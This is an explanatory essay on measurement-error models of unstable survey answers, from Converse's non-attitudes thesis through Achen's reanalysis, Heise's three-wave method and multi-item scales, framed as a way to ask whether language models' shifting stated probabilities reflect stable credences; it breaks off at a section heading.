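# Measurement-Error Models of Unstable Survey Answers, and Whether They Justify Attributing Stable Credences to Language Models

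## Unstable survey answers and the claim that many people have no opinion

A measurement-error model of survey answers is a statistical model that splits each answer into a part that reflects the respondent's position and a part that is random. Political scientists took up such models in the 1970s to explain why people who answer the same policy question twice, a couple of years apart, often give different answers. One explanation is that many of them have no opinion and pick an answer more or less at random. The other is that they have stable opinions which single questions measure poorly, and that averaging answers to many questions would reveal those opinions. Language models also give unstable answers, since the probabilities they state shift with the wording of the request. Whether the second explanation applies to them too depends on what research has established about people, and the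 argument about people starts with the American political scientist Philip Converse.

### Converse's panel

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared how closely political opinions are connected among ordinary citizens and among politicians. He called this connection constraint. When constraint is high, a person's position on one issue helps predict their position on others. For instance, someone who opposes expanding Social Security will probably also oppose nationalising private industry. Converse measured constraint with coefficients, where 0 means that one position is no help in predicting another and 1 means that the prediction is perfect. Between pairs of domestic issues, the average coefficient was .53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and .23 among the general public. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, it was .25 for the candidates and .11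 for the public. Converse had adapted the wording of the questions for the candidates, which may explain some of the gap.

Low constraint could arise even if people hold real opinions. Citizens might combine positions in ways that are peculiar to them but make sense to them, and a coefficient for the whole population would not reflect this. But each person should then at least give the same answers when interviewed again.

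The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center could check this because it had run a panel, a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, with rounds (or waves) in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The *1956-1960 Panel Study* of the American National Election Studies (ANES) covers 1,132 people interviewed face to face in all three years. One item, or single question, asked whether they agreed that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. Another asked whether they agreed that the government in Washington ought to make sure that everyone who wants to work can find a job. Interviewers began by saying that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything. In 1960 they also asked, for each item, whether the respondent had an opinion. Those who did chose from five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with "not sure,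 it depends" in the middle. So the people whose answers Converse analysed had chosen to give an opinion when they could easily have said they had none.

Their answers still changed a great deal. On a typical item, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Converse guessed that the figure for members of Congress would be 18 in 20, but he had no panel of politicians and inferred this from roll-call votes. Tom Smith's review of the dispute, *Nonattitudes* (1981), puts the correlations between answers two years apart at .3 to .5. Answers about the treatment of Black Americans and about guaranteed jobs were among the more stable, those about foreign aid were less stable, and those on the power and housing item were the least stable. Party loyalty was far more stable than any of them.

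The pattern also appeared after the 1950s. *Plus ça change…* (Converse and Markus 1979) found nearly the same contrast between party loyalty and issue positions in a second panel, from 1972 to 1976. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1992) examined a 1980 panel in which only 45 to 55 percent of people repeated their answer after six months, when chance alone would have produced about 30 percent.

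### Reliability and stability

Understanding Converse's interpretation of these numbers requires a few statistical terms. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely they spread. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from –1 through 0 to 1. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) note in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that a correlation of .30 to .40 is "barely visible in a scatter plot". Random error is the part of an answer that follows no pattern and is unrelated to the person's position, such as the effect of a misheard word or a passing mood.

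Suppose four people hold fixed positions on a scale from 1 to 5, and random error pushes each answer up or down by one point.

| Person | Position held | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The positions have a variance of 1. The answers have a variance of 2 in each wave, because the error adds its own variance. Reliability, as *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes* (Erikson 1979) defines it, is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from the positions, which is one half here. Stability is the correlation between the positions themselves at the two times, which is 1 here because nobody has moved. The correlation between the two columns of answers is .5.

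Now suppose the question records every position exactly, but people have changed their minds, so their old and new positions correlate at only .5. The correlation between answers is again .5. If the errors are independent and the item is equally reliable both times, the observed correlation equals reliability multiplied by stability, so two waves are not enough to estimate each separately.

A third wave of interviews can help distinguish real change from random variation in answers. If people change their minds gradually, the changes accumulate, so a correlation of .5 over two years should fall to about .25 over four (.5 times .5), and a correlation of .3 should fall to .09. If people's positions stay the same and only their answers vary, the four-year correlation should match the two-year one. In the Michigan panel, the two matched or nearly matched. People's 1956 answers predicted their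 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. Tom Smith adds a second reason to doubt real change: the overall split of opinion hardly moved between waves, so thousands of conversions in each direction would have had to cancel out across the electorate.

The flat correlations are strong evidence against gradual change of mind. They are no evidence that people lack opinions, because Ann, Bob, Carla and David, whose positions are fixed, would produce the same ones. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, later attributed the Michigan figures to fixed opinions and vague questions. Converse had drawn the more drastic conclusion that many people have no opinion.

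### The black-and-white model

Converse's model divides the population into two groups on any given issue. People in one group have an opinion and never change it, so they always give the same answer. Everyone else answers at random, so a person's answer in one wave does not help predict their answer in the next. The model does not specify the sizes of the two groups, and the observed correlation between waves depends on them. The random answers need not split evenly. When critics objected that the actual answers did not look like fair coin tosses, Converse replied that the coin could be biased.

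Converse reached this model partly by elimination. He argued that no single process of change common to all respondents could produce the flat correlations, and that only two mixtures of two processes could. One was the black-and-white model, and the other required some people to switch sides deliberately at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense. But he took a process of change to be a fixed set of probabilities for moving from one answer to another between waves. His argument therefore does not rule out a model in which a person's hidden position stays fixed and error scatters their answers around it.

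The model does predict, though, that the moderate correlation between waves will split into two very different ones when respondents are divided by whether they switched sides between the first two waves. Converse tested this. Suppose 100 people give an opinion on an issue, 30 with fixed opinions and 70 choosing a side at random with equal odds. Between the first two waves, about 35 of the random respondents will switch sides and 35 will repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switches is therefore answering at random, so the switchers' answers in the second and third waves should correlate at zero. The 65 people who repeated their answer include 30 with fixed opinions and 35 who did so by chance, so their correlation should be about 30/65, or .46.

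Converse tried this first on power and housing, where he expected the best fit. The item was the most ideological in the set and also the least stable. He reasoned that people who understood it would not easily give up their view, and that little had happened in those years to change their minds about electric power. On other items, the school desegregation crisis at Little Rock and the exposés of wasted foreign aid might have done so. Electric power was also remote enough from most people's lives to invite meaningless answers.

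Converse used the overall correlation of .24 between 1956 and 1958 to predict correlations of .00 among the switchers and .47 among the repeaters. The observed correlations were .004 and .49.

Converse's footnote does not show how .24 leads to .47. The coin-tossing arithmetic above would give only .39 from .24, and it needs a starting value of about .31 to give .47. In a later reply to critics, *Comment*, Converse (1974) put the square of the item's wave-to-wave correlation at roughly 10 percent, which means a correlation of about .32. The .24 is probably the inconsistent figure, perhaps because it is a different kind of coefficient, and the prediction looks sound.

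The other items fitted less well. On one, the two correlations were .07 and .35. Converse thought that none of these items deviated very far from the model, but that none was likely to pass a formal test of fit. He attributed the discrepancy to a small "third force" of people who had really moved from one opinion to another, and he conceded that no decisive mathematical test could confirm this. Ten years later he said the model should not be used on those items at all, because they violate its assumption that nobody's true attitude changes. Only one of the eight items therefore fits the model closely, and the claim that random answering dominates the other seven rests on their resemblance to that one.

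Even for power and housing, Converse recognized another possible description of the apparently random respondents. They might care about the issue but be so evenly torn that they come down on either side half the time. He found this absurd, because it would mean that some people had firm views and everyone else was perfectly torn, with nobody leaning 60–40 or 80–20. He also rejected the explanation that the item was badly written. Politicians were actually fighting over these issues, and people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, approaching the steadiness of party loyalty. This suggests that a question can work well for people who care about the issue and fail for those who do not, but later researchers who looked for similar differences got mixed results.

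### Non-attitudes

Converse's 1970 essay *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes* gave the name "non-attitude" to a survey answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. According to Converse, people give such answers to hide their ignorance, to please the interviewer, or because they feel obliged to say something. He later distinguished these hidden non-attitudes from "self-confessed" ones, where respondents openly declined to take a side.

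The line between having an opinion and having none is blurry. Tom Smith collected Converse's descriptions of non-attitudes, which range from "meaningless opinions that vary randomly" to "very ad hoc feelings". The first suggests a person who has no idea what the question is about, while the second could describe someone who understands the question, has never thought about it, and forms a sincere view on the spot. In 1970 Converse distinguished people without an attitude from people who are ambivalent, but when he applied the black-and-white model, he counted undecided respondents as having no attitude.

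Other research strongly suggests that people offer opinions they cannot really have. Tom Smith's review cites a national survey in which 26 to 31 percent of respondents took a position on two extremely obscure bills, and a Cincinnati study in which 33 percent took sides on a law that did not exist. But these answers were often not random. Many people who were asked about a "Monetary Control Act" assumed that it would fight inflation and answered accordingly, although it dealt with bank regulation. Someone who guesses in this way could well make the same guess two years later and appear to have a stable opinion.

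According to Eric Smith's *The Unchanging American Voter* (1989), scholars before the voting studies of the 1940s tended to assume, on little evidence, that citizens knew a good deal about politics. The surveys that followed showed that most voters knew little. Converse went further, arguing that on any one issue large parts of the electorate had no meaningful belief at all. He estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had real opinions on power and housing, and that people with real opinions were not a clear majority on any of the eight issues. They were not always the same people from one issue to the next, since one voter might care about civil rights and another about foreign aid.

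If many people have no opinion and answer at random, polls make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose that 30 respondents in 100 have real opinions, that 24 of those 30 favour a policy, and that the other 70 toss coins. The poll will show about 59 percent in favour, when the figure among people who have a view is 80 percent. A deeper worry is that voters can hardly reward or punish politicians for their policies if they have no preferences about policy. Without such preferences, Achen wrote, "democratic theory loses its starting point". If measurement error explains the instability, most of this worry goes away.

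### Credences and language models

Respondents to the survey items above say whether they are for or against something. The later question about language models is instead about credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of .8 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but not certain.

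A language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It starts from a prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw less probable tokens more often. At low temperatures it nearly always draws the most probable one.

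The probability a model states is easy to confuse with the probability that it will give that answer. Asked for the chance of rain, a model might assign the token "70" a probability of .6 and the token "80" a probability of .3. Over many runs, it would then answer 70 percent about six times in ten and 80 percent about three times in ten. The stated probabilities are .7 and .8, and the probabilities of giving those answers are .6 and .3. If the prompt asks for a yes or no instead, researchers sometimes take the probability of the token "Yes" as the model's probability that the proposition is true.

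A model's answers can therefore vary for two reasons. First, repeated sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can deal with this by averaging many samples or by always taking the most likely token. Second, rewording the prompt changes the token probabilities, and researchers can't measure the size of that effect by sampling repeatedly from a single wording.

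## The measurement-error model: a fixed attitude plus random error

The main rival to Converse's black-and-white model does not sort people into those with opinions and those without. It gives everyone a position and treats each answer as that position plus some error. In symbols,

W = X + e,

where W is the answer, X is the person's attitude and e is the error in that particular answer. Someone whose attitude is 2 on the five-point scale and who answers 3 has made an error of +1. Nobody can observe X or e directly. But if the errors meet certain conditions, researchers can work out how much of the variation in a whole population's answers comes from each.

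Psychologists developed this model for mental tests and call X the true score. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, applies their definition to surveys: a person's true score is the average answer that person would give if we could ask the same question many times afresh. Having a true score is no evidence of having an opinion, because people who answer by tossing a coin also have an average answer and therefore a true score. Erikson makes this point in a note to *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*. In his version of the black-and-white model, people without an opinion on power and housing have a .586 probability of answering in favour, and that probability is formally their true position.

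The model makes four assumptions about the errors:

- For each person they average zero, so answers overshoot the attitude as much as they undershoot it.
- They are unrelated to the attitude. People who favour a policy do not tend to err in one direction and people who oppose it in the other.
- They are unrelated to each other, both across questions and across waves. Someone who misreads a question in 1956 is no more likely than anyone else to misread it the same way in 1958.
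- They are unrelated to attitudes in other waves. A slip of the tongue in 1956 does not alter what the person thinks in 1958.

A violation of the first assumption can go unnoticed because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any correlation. If a question's wording raises everyone's answer by half a point, the question can be highly reliable and still misstate the average opinion.

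The second assumption fails at the ends of the scale. If a person's true position is "agree strongly", any error makes the recorded answer less favourable, since there is no higher category. Achen recognised this and expected the effect to be small with five categories. To check, he merged the five categories into three, which should have made the problem worse, but the results were almost identical.

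### How error weakens correlations

Suppose researchers want to know how closely attitudes on two issues are related, but they have only the answers. The correlation between two sets of scores is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). Random error does not affect the covariance, because errors that are unrelated to everything else cannot make two sets of answers move together. But it increases both standard deviations, so the correlation between the answers is weaker than the correlation between the attitudes.

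The size of the shrinkage follows from the definition of reliability. If reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from attitudes, the standard deviation of the attitudes equals the standard deviation of the answers times the square root of the reliability. Substituting this for both items gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of item 1 × reliability of item 2).

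Statisticians call this attenuation. If attitudes on two issues correlate at .5 and each item has a reliability of .4, the answers will correlate at only .2. The formula also works in reverse. Someone who knows that both reliabilities are .4 can divide the observed .2 by .4 and recover the true .5. Low constraint among ordinary citizens could therefore come partly from poor questions. (Converse's own constraint coefficients are gammas, which run higher than ordinary correlations, so they cannot go straight into this formula.)

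The correlation between two waves of answers to the same question gives only the product of reliability and stability. A correlation of .45 could come from a reliability of .6 and a stability of .75, or from many other pairs. Discussing a similar problem, Eric Smith wrote that researchers with only test-retest data would need to make "heroic assumptions" to tell the two apart.

### Separating error from change

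The sociologist David Heise published a solution in 1969 that uses a third wave, and Alwin sets out how it works. Write r12 for the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, and r23 and r13 for the other two pairs. Let R be the reliability of the question, the same in every wave, and let s12 and s23 be the stability of attitudes over each interval. Then

r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23.

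The third equation needs a further assumption, which statisticians call the Markov assumption: attitudes in wave 1 affect attitudes in wave 3 only through attitudes in wave 2. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability. Dividing r13 by that reliability then gives the stability over the whole period:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

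stability between waves 1 and 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23).

The method works because change accumulates with time, whereas random error does not.

If r12 = r23 = .45 and r13 = .42, values in the range of the Michigan panel, the reliability is .2025/.42, or about .48, and the four-year stability is .1764/.2025, or about .87. Slightly more than half of the variance in answers is then error, and attitudes change little in four years. If r13 were .20 instead, the reliability would be about 1, and nearly all the instability would be real change.

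Heise assumed that reliability stays constant. In 1970, David and James Wiley proposed instead that the error variance stays constant, because error belongs to the question and the question has not changed. Their method finds the error variance in the middle wave, then subtracts it from the total variance in the other two. In the example above, if the answers have a variance of 1 in wave 2, the error variance is .52. If the variance of the answers rises to 1.2 in wave 3, the Wileys would attribute the increase to attitudes and put the reliability in that wave at .57. Alwin objects that error also depends on who is answering. Heise's method and the Wileys' always give the same results for the middle wave, and they do so for all three waves if the variance of the answers does not change.

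According to Erikson, Achen instead assumed that the change in people's attitudes over the first interval was unrelated to the change over the second. If the variances are equal, the reliability is then r12 + r23 – r13, which is .48 in the example. The three methods therefore give similar results when the correlations are as similar to one another as they were in the Michigan panel.

### Achen's reanalysis

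Achen blamed the error on vague questions and vague response categories. For example, a person who wants private electricity companies and public housing has a clear position but no obvious answer to a question about leaving "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. That person might think mainly of electricity in one interview and of housing in the next. The line between agreeing strongly and agreeing "not very strongly" is also unclear, and the same person might draw it in different places on different days. Achen pointed out that Converse himself had revised the questions for politicians because their simplistic wording made them hard to answer.

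Some independent evidence supports the idea that response categories matter. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five three-wave panels and found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable.

Achen applied his model to the Michigan panel and concluded that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. The raw correlations between successive waves were about .3 to .5. Erikson used the Wileys' method to correct for measurement error in the same panel and found an average stability of .87 over the first two years and .97 over the second two, or .84 over all four.

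The claim that people's attitudes barely move between one presidential election and the next is compatible with a good deal of change over a lifetime. Erikson calculated that if a stability of .84 held for each successive four-year period, attitudes 32 years apart would correlate at only .25.

Erikson also tested two ways in which these high figures could be wrong. The first was that people might have paid less attention to politics in 1958, when there was no presidential election, and answered less reliably. An unreliable middle wave would lower r12 and r23 but not r13, and so make attitudes look more stable than they were. Age, race, religion, education, occupation and region predicted the 1958 answers better than those from the other years, whereas they should have predicted them less well if the 1958 answers had been unusually noisy. The second was that the method treats the steps between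 response categories as equal. Erikson reduced the answers to pro and con and used a model in which a person's hidden position determines only the probability of a pro answer. The estimates of stability were slightly higher.

Achen next tested whether the error came from the questions or from the respondents. Vague questions should be vague for everyone, so the amount of error should be similar across the population. If Converse was right, the error should be concentrated among people who know and care little about politics. Achen estimated an error variance for each respondent and tried to predict it from the respondent's characteristics. The predictions were poor, and he concluded that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions.

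This test is weaker than it looks, because three answers give only a very rough estimate of how much one person's answers vary. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from three readings has a standard deviation as large as the variance itself. Most of the differences Achen was trying to predict could therefore have been noise, which no characteristic can predict. Achen acknowledged that this would lower his correlations, but replied that they were so low that even a very substantial upward revision would not change his conclusion. He could not estimate the size of that revision without further assumptions.

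A different design avoids the problem by comparing groups of people instead of estimating a separate error for each person. It uses structural equation models, which estimate several latent variables and the correlations between them at once, inferring each variable from answers to several questions. Judd and Milburn applied such a model to the debate over public attitudes in *The Structure of Attitude Systems in the General Public* (1980). Norpoth and Lodge used another in *The Difference between Attitudes and Nonattitudes in the Mass Public* (1985), with data from 184 adults on Long Island. They used more than one measure of each person's position on four policy issues, party loyalty, and liberal or conservative identification, and split the sample into politically sophisticated and unsophisticated halves.

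The sophisticated half answered more reliably, contrary to what Achen had found, and their latent positions were more closely correlated. The second result is harder to explain by measurement error alone. The model had already removed the effect of unreliable answers, so if the two groups differed only in how much error their answers contained, the corrected correlations should have been about the same. The sample was small and local, and Norpoth and Lodge did not rule out that the questions were also faulty.

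### When the assumptions fail

Even when every assumption holds, three waves give imprecise estimates, because the formulas multiply and divide correlations that each contain sampling error. If the four-year correlation in the worked example had been .38 instead of .42, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a sample of several hundred, the estimated stability would have fallen from .87 to .71. With a correlation of .46, it would have risen to 1.04, which is impossible. Averaging over several items, as Erikson did, makes the result steadier. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, a study of this type of model, warns that the reliability estimates can also vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low.

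Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's formulas to 265 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using a panel with waves in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was .92 for questions of fact and .66 for attitudes. Demographic and religious facts that cannot change, such as a person's month of birth, should have a stability of 1, and the estimates for them were all close to that. But the formula also gave a few reliabilities of around 1.1, and one of 10, although reliability cannot exceed 1.

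That item asked about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. A reliability of 10 can arise only if the four-year correlation is much smaller than the product of the two-year ones. The likely reason is that Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush between the second and third waves, so people who trusted the executive branch in 2006 were often not the people who trusted it in 2010. This violation is obvious because the result is absurd, but others produce plausible numbers, as the following invented cases show.

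| What is really happening | Two-year correlations | Four-year correlation | Estimated reliability | Estimated four-year stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold, with a reliability of .48 and a stability of .87 | .45 | .42 | .48 | .87 |
| Attitudes never change and the reliability is .40, but some error carries over to the next interview | .45 | .40 | .51 | .79 |
| Attitudes never change and explain 40 percent of the variance, and a permanent habit of agreeing explains another 10 percent | .50 | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
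| The reliability is .80, but 40 percent of the variance in real opinions comes from passing views | .45 | .42 | .48 | .87 |

In the second case, people partly remember their last answer and repeat it, but have forgotten it by the interview after that. This raises the two-year correlations but not the four-year one, so the question seems more reliable than it is and attitudes seem less stable than they are. Memory is unlikely to matter much over two years, but it could over shorter intervals. Reinterviews in the General Social Survey's 1973 and 1974 panels came an average of about 47 and 80 days after the first interview. Alwin reports that shorter intervals generally produce higher estimates of reliability and suspects that people remember their answers or try to be consistent.

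In the third case, the error is the same in every wave. A person may tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, or misunderstand a question the same way each time, and the formulas include these errors in the true score. Achen had evidence against a general habit of agreeing. The Michigan panel had two questions on civil rights and another two on foreign aid and isolationism. To give liberal answers to both questions in either pair, people had to agree with one and disagree with the other, so a habit of agreeing should have weakened the correlation within each pair. Yet after correction for error, these two pairs had the highest correlations of all. Agreement bias is therefore unlikely to have produced the stability Achen found, but this evidence does not rule out a stable misreading of a single question. Ruling that out requires several differently worded items on the same issue,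 which a later section discusses.

The fourth case undermines Achen's interpretation the most. Suppose a question records opinions quite accurately, with a reliability of .80, and 60 percent of the variance in those opinions comes from lasting views, whose four-year stability is .87. The other 40 percent comes from views that people sincerely hold on the day of the interview but drop before the next one. A person might read a story about corruption in foreign aid, oppose aid for some months, and then drift back. The correlations between answers would be .45, .45 and .42, as in the first case, so the formulas would again give a reliability of .48 and a stability of .87. Those figures correctly describe the lasting views, but most of the variance counted as error would come from real, temporary opinions.

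The Markov assumption rules this case out, because someone who returns to an earlier view is influenced by wave 1 in a way that wave 2 does not capture. Hout and Hastings suspect a similar pattern in employment. Among people out of work in 2008 because of the recession, those who had a job in 2006 were probably more likely to have one in 2010. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even minor departures from the assumption can badly bias the estimates. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, argues that such assumptions have led researchers to overestimate how stable people's media habits are. Passing opinions would also explain why reliabilities are higher when interviews are closer together, since fewer of those opinions would have faded by the next interview.

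In 1974, John Pierce and Douglas Rose used Heise's method to argue that the attitudes behind the Michigan answers were stable, and they gave a figure of 99 percent for power and housing. Converse replied that most readers would take this for the squared correlation between the answers people had actually given, which was only about 10 percent. Tom Smith wrote that Pierce and Rose were right to distinguish an attitude from the answer that expresses it, but he found their reasoning circular, because anyone who assumes from the start that attitudes are stable will take every change of answer as proof of error. The assumption leaves no room for people whose answers vary because their views are weak or made up on the spot.

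Three waves cannot show whether Heise's model is right, because they provide three correlations and the model has three unknowns. It can reproduce almost any set of correlations exactly, so a good fit is no evidence for it. A model in which some respondents have stable attitudes and others answer at random can fit the same correlations. More waves make a test possible. With four, the model implies that r14 × r23 should equal r13 × r24, which may not hold in the data. With five, there are ten correlations and only five unknowns (the reliability and four stabilities).

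Feldman's *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990) used five survey waves. He first checked how well the measurement models fitted and then looked for the causes of the instability. Some of the evidence supported measurement error and some supported non-attitudes, and he concluded that neither model could adequately account for people's answers.

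## Averaging many questions on the same issue

The three-wave method tries to separate error from change after the interviews are over, and it depends on an assumption about how attitudes change. Researchers can also reduce the error itself by asking several questions on the same issue and averaging the answers into what is called a multi-item scale. Someone who misreads one question about economic policy will probably read most of the others correctly, so the average of ten answers should lie closer to that person's position than a single answer does.

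### Why the error shrinks

Suppose a survey asks K questions about the same attitude X. Each answer is X plus an error peculiar to that question, so the average answer is

average = X + (e1 + e2 + … + eK) / K.

Averaging leaves X unchanged because every answer contains it. The variance of a sum of unrelated errors is the sum of their variances, so if each of the K errors has variance σ²e, their sum has variance Kσ²e. Averaging divides this sum by K, which divides its variance by K². The error in the average therefore has variance Kσ²e/K², or σ²e/K.

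As before, Ann's position is 2 and her answers are always one point too high or too low. If she answers two questions on the issue, both errors are +1 a quarter of the time, both are –1 a quarter of the time, and they cancel out otherwise. The error in her average is +1, –1 or 0, with a variance of one half, compared with 1 for a single answer. Averaging four questions removes 75 percent of the error variance, ten removes 90 percent and 23 removes 96 percent, so the first few questions provide most of the benefit.

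Averaging reduces the error variance to σ²e/K only if the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors in any two questions correlate at c, the variance of the average error is σ²e × (1 + (K – 1)c)/K, which never falls below cσ²e however many questions the survey asks. With c at .1, 23 questions leave about 14 percent of the original error variance instead of 4 percent. Averaging does not remove the effect of a habit that influences every answer in the same way, such as agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out.

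The reliability of the scale follows directly. If a single question has reliability R, attitudes account for a share R of the variance in answers and error for 1 – R. Averaging K questions divides the error share by K, so

reliability of the scale = R / (R + (1 – R)/K) = KR / (1 + (K – 1)R).

The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of several questions. If a single question has a reliability of .4, the average of two questions has a reliability of .57, the average of four has .73, and the average of ten has .87. Reaching .90 takes 14 questions, and reaching .95 takes 29.

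Textbooks usually derive the formula for parallel questions, which measure exactly the same thing with the same amount of error, but few sets of policy questions are parallel. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that long scales don't need parallel questions. If researchers draw questions at random from a very large pool and the errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even if the questions measure many different things.

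High reliability is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures a single attitude. Suppose half the questions on a long scale concern taxes and half concern abortion, in a population where views on the two are unrelated. The scale would measure the average of the two attitudes very precisely, but someone on the left on taxes and on the right on abortion would get the same score as a moderate on both.

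### Cronbach's alpha

Using the formula requires an estimate of R, and a single survey can supply one. Researchers can split the questions into two halves, correlate people's scores on them, and apply the formula with K = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full scale. The trouble is that different splits give different results. The psychologist Lee Cronbach offered a way round this. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that the following coefficient is the mean of the split-half coefficients from all the possible splits:

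α = K/(K – 1) × (1 – sum of the variances of the separate answers / variance of their total).

If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. The more closely the answers rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total and the higher alpha. Suppose four questions each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of .4. The variance of the total is 4 + 12 × .4, or 8.8, since each of the six pairs counts twice. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 – 4/8.8), or .73. The Spearman-Brown formula gave the same figure for four questions with a reliability of .4, because alpha is that formula with R replaced by the average covariance between questions divided by their average variance.

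Alpha and Heise's three-wave method count different things as error. Alpha counts anything peculiar to one question as error, even a firm opinion about one policy, which Heise's method would count as part of the true score. Heise's method treats passing views as error, such as when someone turns against every form of foreign aid for a few months. That shift raises alpha because all the answers about aid move together.

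A high alpha is therefore no evidence that attitudes last. To test whether they do, researchers must ask the same people many questions on the same subject, then repeat all the questions later.

### Four election panels

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, ran this test on four ANES panels: the Michigan panel of 1956–60, its successor of 1972–76, and two from the 1990s. They grouped the questions into broad areas, such as economic policy and moral issues, and combined the answers in each area into one score using factor analysis, which gives more weight to questions whose answers correlate more strongly with the rest. Simple averages produced similar results.

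In the 1990s panels, answers to a single question correlated at .46 on average between two waves. For the scales, the average correlation was .77. The correlation for party identification, the standard example of a stable political attitude, was .79. Measured with scales, issue positions therefore looked almost as stable as party identification, although Converse had found a wide gap between the two.

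That comparison favors the issue scales a little, because a scale of twenty or so questions has very little random error left to correct for, while the measure of party identification still has some. *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, Ansolabehere's slides for a talk on this research, puts random error at about half of the variance in a typical issue question and about a seventh of the variance in party identification. Dividing .79 by the remaining six sevenths gives .92 as the correlation between people's real party loyalties in two waves. With random error removed from both measures, party loyalty is still clearly more stable than issue positions.

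The share of variance due to random error also varies between studies and is not always one half. In *Measurement Error When Surveying Issue Positions*, 3,175 Finns answered ten policy questions twice in April 2023, with different response scales each time. On average, random error made up only 23 percent of the variance, and 76 percent reflected people's positions. The short interval between the two answers may explain part of the difference.

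Ansolabehere and colleagues ran a simulation to isolate the effect of the number of questions, using the economic questions that the panel had asked in both 1990 and 1992. They drew random subsets of every size from 1 to 23, built a scale from each subset in both years, and correlated the two years' scores. The average correlation was .41 with one question, .57 with four and .76 with all 23.

### Working out the curve by hand

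The averaging model predicts the shape of this curve. Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of .95, meaning that the variance of true attitudes is .95 times the variance of the errors in a single question. They also estimated a correlation of .79 between people's true economic attitudes in 1990 and 1992. The reliability of a K-question scale is then .95K/(.95K + 1), and multiplying it by .79 gives the predicted correlation between the 1990 and 1992 scales.

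| Questions averaged | Reliability | Predicted correlation | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .49 | .38 | .41 |
| 4 | .79 | .63 | .57 |
| 10 | .90 | .71 | |
| 23 | .96 | .76 | .76 |

The prediction is close at both ends and too high in the middle. Adjusting the two estimates does not fix this, because any curve of this form that passes through .41 and .76 gives about .64 for the four-question scale, even further from the reported .57.

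The most likely explanation is that some of what the model treats as random error persists from one wave to the next, a kind of error that Ansolabehere and colleagues considered. When people misunderstand a question the same way in 1990 and 1992, the correlation between their two answers rises. But misunderstandings of different questions are unrelated, so in a scale of K questions their contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/K, like the rest of the error. Comparing single questions with scales therefore understates how much error averaging removes.

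Some invented numbers show that this could produce the gap. Suppose that the attitude common to all the questions accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each answer and correlates at .84 between the two waves. The other 80 percent is peculiar to each question, and correlates at .30 between waves. The correlation between two K-question scales is then

(.20 × .84 + .80 × .30/K) / (.20 + .80/K).

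This comes to .41 for one question, .57 for four and .76 for 23, which matches all three reported figures. A model with three adjustable numbers can easily match three results, so the match is weak evidence for it. But the simple model implies a correlation of .49 between answers to two different economic questions in the same survey, while the model with persistent errors implies .20.

Ansolabehere and colleagues built pairs of scales from the economic questions in the 1996 survey, with one to 17 questions in each scale and none shared within a pair, and correlated the two scales in each pair. The simple model predicts a correlation of .94 between two 17-question scales, while the model with persistent errors predicts .81. The axis of their plot of these correlations stops at .85, which suggests that the lower figure is closer to the actual correlation. The 1996 questions differ from those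 in the earlier panel, so the two sets of estimates need not agree exactly.

The persistent part may be real opinion rather than error. A person who generally favours a smaller government but has always supported public health insurance would also give the same unusual answer in both waves. Ellis and Sijtsma found in simulations that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts too much improvement for short tests that measure several things at once. A set of economic questions that each measure a separate lasting opinion would be such a test. If the questions do measure separate opinions, averaging them removes some real opinions about particular policies along with the noise.

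The simple model gives an estimate of .79 for true attitudes, and the alternative gives a similar one, .84. Both are close to the figures Erikson obtained from the 1956–60 panel using the Wileys' method. We can therefore be more confident that something in people's economic answers lasts for years than that any particular account of the error is right.

### When another question does harm

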